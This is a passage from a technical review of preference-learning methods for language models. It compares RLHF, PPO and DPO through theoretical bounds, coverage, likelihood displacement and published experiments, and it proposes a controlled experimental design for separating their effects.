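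Setting log|Π| to 100 is optimistic. A parameter stored in 16 bits has 2^16 possible values and adds 11.1 to log|Π|, so nine such parameters bring it to about 100. A billion parameters bring it to 11 billion, which raises the bound at R_max = 1 from 0.47 to about 4,900. This count is crude because many parameter settings produce nearly the same policy, but nobody has proved that a much smaller count covers a large network.

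Some of the inputs are also hard to measure.

| Input | What a developer can find out |
|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | The exact value |
| V_max | A value imposed by clipping, or the largest difference among sampled responses |
| Coverage of a comparator | An estimate, if the developer can sample from the comparator and compute its probabilities |
| R_max | Reward differences for individual pairs, from many votes on each |
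| Realisability | Nothing direct, because it depends on the unobserved true reward |

Even the coverage estimate is unreliable. Suppose a comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy is 8 nats and its log-ratios are normally distributed. Their variance is then 16, and the coverage coefficient is e^16, or about 9 million. The responses that contribute most to the coefficient have log-ratios four standard deviations above the mean, so an estimate from 1,000 samples will usually be several times too low.

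### How many gradient steps RLHF needs

Nearly all the guarantees assume that training finds the exact optimum. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, replace that assumption with a count of gradient steps in the policy stage. They assume a reward that is linear in known features and a log-linear policy. With n prompts and T steps, the regularised gap is at most of order

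- T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), if each step uses all the prompts
- T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), if each step uses one prompt chosen at random

The optimisation and prompt terms are equal at T = n² in the first case and T = n⁴ in the second. With 10,000 prompts, that is 10^8 and 10^16 steps. After a million steps, the optimisation terms are 0.032 and 0.178, while the prompt term is 0.01, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, so the slow rates may come from the proof. Li and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, all points where the gradient on the training prompts is zero have the same training value. Gradient ascent therefore can't settle at a poor local optimum in their setting, but the proof doesn't extend to a neural network.

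This result assumes that the true rewards are known, so it can't replace the bounds for learning from comparisons. If the prompts are varied enough, the training optimum is exactly the true optimum, which would not be the case if the rewards were learned from noisy votes. Each gradient step also uses the exact average over a prompt's responses, which PPO has to estimate from samples. The analysis also assumes that a prompt has no more possible responses than there are features. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the predicted rate in n, and the gap fell as the number of steps grew.

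### How much PPO's settings matter

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of optimisation on language models by training CodeLlama-34B on APPS, a set of programming problems. They gave PPO a reward of 10 for each program that passed the tests. Since the tests are a nearly perfect reward, errors in a learned reward model can't explain the differences. The figures are the shares of problems solved by at least one of five generated programs.

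| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Also normalising the advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Also using larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Also moving the reference policy | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better a response is than expected, and normalising puts these estimates on a common scale. Iterated DPO beats the first version of PPO by 16 points on introductory problems and loses to the last version by 10. Changing PPO's settings therefore reverses the ranking on the same model and tests. A comparison with a badly tuned PPO gives little evidence about whether a separate reward model helps.

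The last change to PPO makes the reference policy follow the policy being trained. The KL penalty then no longer measures distance from the original model, so the gain from this change can't count as a reduction in optimisation error for J_β.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when training on a single, correctly labelled comparison. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study this effect, which they call likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss can still fall because it depends only on the margin between the two responses.

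They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer is one token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, and the last column lists some of the tokens whose probability increased.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token, before and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
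|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96, 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

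Earlier work had attributed this behavior to limited model capacity, training on several examples or tokens at once, and the initial fine-tuning. Training on several examples or tokens can't explain it here, because the experiment used one prompt and one token. The initial fine-tuning isn't necessary either, because models without it behaved similarly. Models trained with IPO also behaved similarly.

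This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. The model represents the text so far as a vector h and gives each token a score, its logit, equal to the inner product of h and that token's vector. If only h is trainable, a DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When those two vectors are similar, their difference can point towards a third token's vector. The following example has three tokens, and "No" starts with a probability of 0.90.

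| Token | Vector | Change in logit per unit of movement | Probability at the start | After 1 unit | After 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.248 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.752 |

The probability of "No" rises relative to that of "Never" throughout training, so the DPO loss keeps falling even as most of the probability moves to "Yes". In a real model, the token vectors also change during training. Razin and colleagues allow for this in their analysis, but they treat every h as a free parameter instead of the output of a network.

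For longer responses, they sum the vectors h along each response, giving H₊ for the preferred response and H₋ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖², and pairs with higher scores lower the preferred response's probability more. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the benchmark SORRY-Bench from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss.

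Coverage and optimisation both contribute here. "Yes" is not in the comparison, so the loss doesn't determine its probability, which depends instead on the gradient steps. A coverage theorem bounds how bad a low-loss policy can be, while Razin and colleagues' analysis helps predict which low-loss policy training will reach. Their single-prompt experiments don't include RLHF, so they don't show whether it would avoid the problem.

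A fall in probability also isn't enough to identify its cause, as Song and colleagues' simulations showed. In Huang and colleagues' example, DPO's exact optimum under the wrong reward function lowers the probability of the safe response S from 0.5 to 0.043 at β = 0.05 and n = 1,000, so the drop doesn't depend on gradient steps. χPO, fitted to the same wrong reward, raises the probability of S to 0.99.

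### Xu and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues first tested the effect of coverage on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept these responses unlikely. This agrees with the theory that RLHF limits how far the policy moves towards responses outside the data.

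Llama 2 7B was trained with DPO, iterated DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of chat responses. On a reward model that no method had used in training, DPO scored 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% of cases and lost 28%.

Iterated DPO closes about 63% of the score gap between DPO and PPO, but it differs from DPO in three ways, any of which could explain the gain. It trains on newly generated responses, it labels them with a learned reward model, which may generalise better than a policy, and it uses the latest policy as the new reference in each round, which lets it move further from the original model.

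A test on the safety dataset SafeRLHF comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage. DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning that model further on the dataset's safe responses before DPO brought the reference policy closer to the comparison data and raised the rate to 71.8%. But it also made the starting model safer, so some of the gain may not come from coverage.

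PPO's lead in helpfulness on this dataset depends on which comparisons DPO was trained on. Relative to an existing model, PPO scores +1.69, and DPO scores −2.86 in the main results. Those DPO figures are the same as those from a run that excluded pairs in which both responses were safe. The excluded pairs contain most of the information about helpfulness, because Xu and colleagues labelled all other pairs by safety. A DPO run that excluded only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe scored +2.46, above PPO, but its safety rate was 80.8%, compared with PPO's 99.5%.

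The largest differences come from programming contests. On CodeContest, where a model could submit ten of its 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 15.2%, iterated DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. Ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, which the model itself might rarely have produced. The labels were unanimous because a program either passes the tests or doesn't. Poor coverage and the unlimited margins that DPO learns from unanimous labels both predict its collapse. Neither PPO nor DPO learned a reward model for these tasks, so the results can't show that reward models need less data.

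### The same labelled data on five datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the labelled data more carefully. They started from TÜLU 2, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and trained both DPO and PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs. Four of the five datasets contained 60,908 pairs and the other had 20,465. The score is an average over categories covering 11 benchmarks.

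| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered much more, since DPO's scores alone varied by 6.3 points across datasets.

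Because the labels are identical, extra human feedback can't explain PPO's advantage. PPO also had a separate reward model, fresh responses and a different optimiser, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The benchmarks also don't measure J or J_β. PPO's models were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematical problems, which can raise accuracy regardless of labellers' preferences.

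A second experiment tested whether the reward model was the limiting factor. The larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench, up from 61.0. Using it to select the best of 16 responses improved on the original policy by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But the average score after PPO training rose only from 62.2 to 62.8 with the larger reward model, mostly because of a five-point gain on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, led to a worse policy, with an average score of 61.6.

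This weakens the idea that a better reward model is enough, but it doesn't contradict the theory. The bounds depend on reward errors on responses from the trained policy and the comparator, while RewardBench measures accuracy on responses from other models. PPO may also not have made full use of the larger reward model.

### Fresh samples and the newest comparisons

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, focuses on fresh samples. According to Ivison and colleagues, it compares IPO on a fixed dataset with several ways of updating or ordering the data online, so a change of loss doesn't explain any difference in results. Online training did clearly better, and neither coverage nor data quality convincingly explained the gap by itself.

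Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at generating good responses. This is evidence against using DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs to measure its value.

More recently, Shi and colleagues (2026) limited the policy class and the reward model class separately in experiments on GPT-2-Large. These experiments can distinguish policy misspecification from reward misspecification better than a comparison of complete methods can. However, the RLHF runs still differ from online DPO in the optimiser and in how they use the reward, and the model is small.

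To connect their theory with larger models, they reinterpret other groups' results. They cite a 2026 comparison by Razin and others on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO learned the reward less well than RLHF did. They also cite experiments by Swamy and colleagues on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, in which online DPO hardly improved on ordinary DPO. They attribute this second result to an inadequate policy class. Both findings are consistent with the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because other causes could produce the same results.

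Shi and colleagues go too far when they attribute PPO's advantage on SafeRLHF and APPS in Xu and colleagues' results to a perfect reward signal. On SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues kept the evaluation models out of training, so PPO didn't have the reward used to judge it. The signal was nearly perfect on APPS, where the tests provided the reward, but iterated DPO got its labels from the same tests, so access to a good reward doesn't by itself explain why PPO did better.

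Shi and colleagues also attribute an early result in which DPO beat PPO to a weak reward model, which was based on GPT-2-Large and trained for three epochs. They may be right, but poor PPO settings could have had the same effect, as they did on APPS.

### Designing a test that separates the explanations

An experimenter can choose a known reward function as the true reward and use the Bradley-Terry model to simulate votes from it. After training, the experimenter can measure the value used in the theorem, plain or regularised, on the policy's responses to new prompts. Regularised value must be calculated with the same β and reference policy for every method, even if each method trains at its own best temperature. Comparing two methods doesn't require the value of the best policy, because that value cancels when one method's gap to the best policy is subtracted from the other's.

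The methods should form a sequence in which each differs from the previous one in a single respect, while the prompts, votes, network sizes and reference policy stay fixed.

| Method | What changes from the previous row |
|---|---|
| DPO on the original votes | |
| DPO on the same pairs, with new votes drawn from a fitted reward model | A separate reward model |
| DPO on new responses, with votes drawn from that reward model | Fresh samples |
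| PPO against that reward model | The policy optimiser and loss |

Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF lack the second row, so they can't show how much of iterated DPO's gain came from the reward model and how much came from new responses.

The experimenter can then vary one assumption at a time:

- **Coverage.** Draw the pairs from a distribution that leaves out one kind of response, keeping the number of pairs and the spread of reward differences the same. Song and colleagues' theory predicts that DPO loses more than RLHF, and that a KL penalty like HyPO's reduces the difference. If the penalty lowers the KL divergence but not the difference in value, something else is responsible.
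- **Model class.** Take the true reward from the reward model's own class, so that realisability holds by construction, and then freeze more and more of the policy's layers. Shi and colleagues' theory predicts that RLHF will come out ahead once the policy can no longer represent the optimum.
- **Fresh samples.** Save all the pairs that an online run collects, then train a new model on them offline in random order, with the same number of updates. If the new model does as well, the benefit came from which responses were in the data and not from when the model saw them.
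- **Optimisation.** Compare the objective that PPO reaches under the fitted reward r̂ with its exact maximum, β log E[exp(r̂(y)/β)], where y comes from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, this average is easy to estimate at β = 1, where no term exceeds 2.7. At β = 0.1 a single term can be as large as 22,026, so the estimate needs far more samples.

Repeating each run with more votes shows whether the error comes from limited data. If the plain gap is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 at 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 votes, it is shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. If it is 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, it contains the same shrinking error plus a constant 0.05, which suggests misspecification or incomplete optimisation.

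The test set also has to be large enough. If a judge compares responses to 512 prompts and the win rate is near 50%, the win rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two independently tested methods has a standard error of 3.1 points. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.0 point. Several training runs with different random seeds are still necessary, because more prompts don't reduce the variation between runs.

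An experimenter can test the Bradley-Terry assumption by drawing each vote from one of several reward functions and measuring the average reward across them. If everything else stays the same, any change in the ranking must come from disagreement among the simulated labellers.
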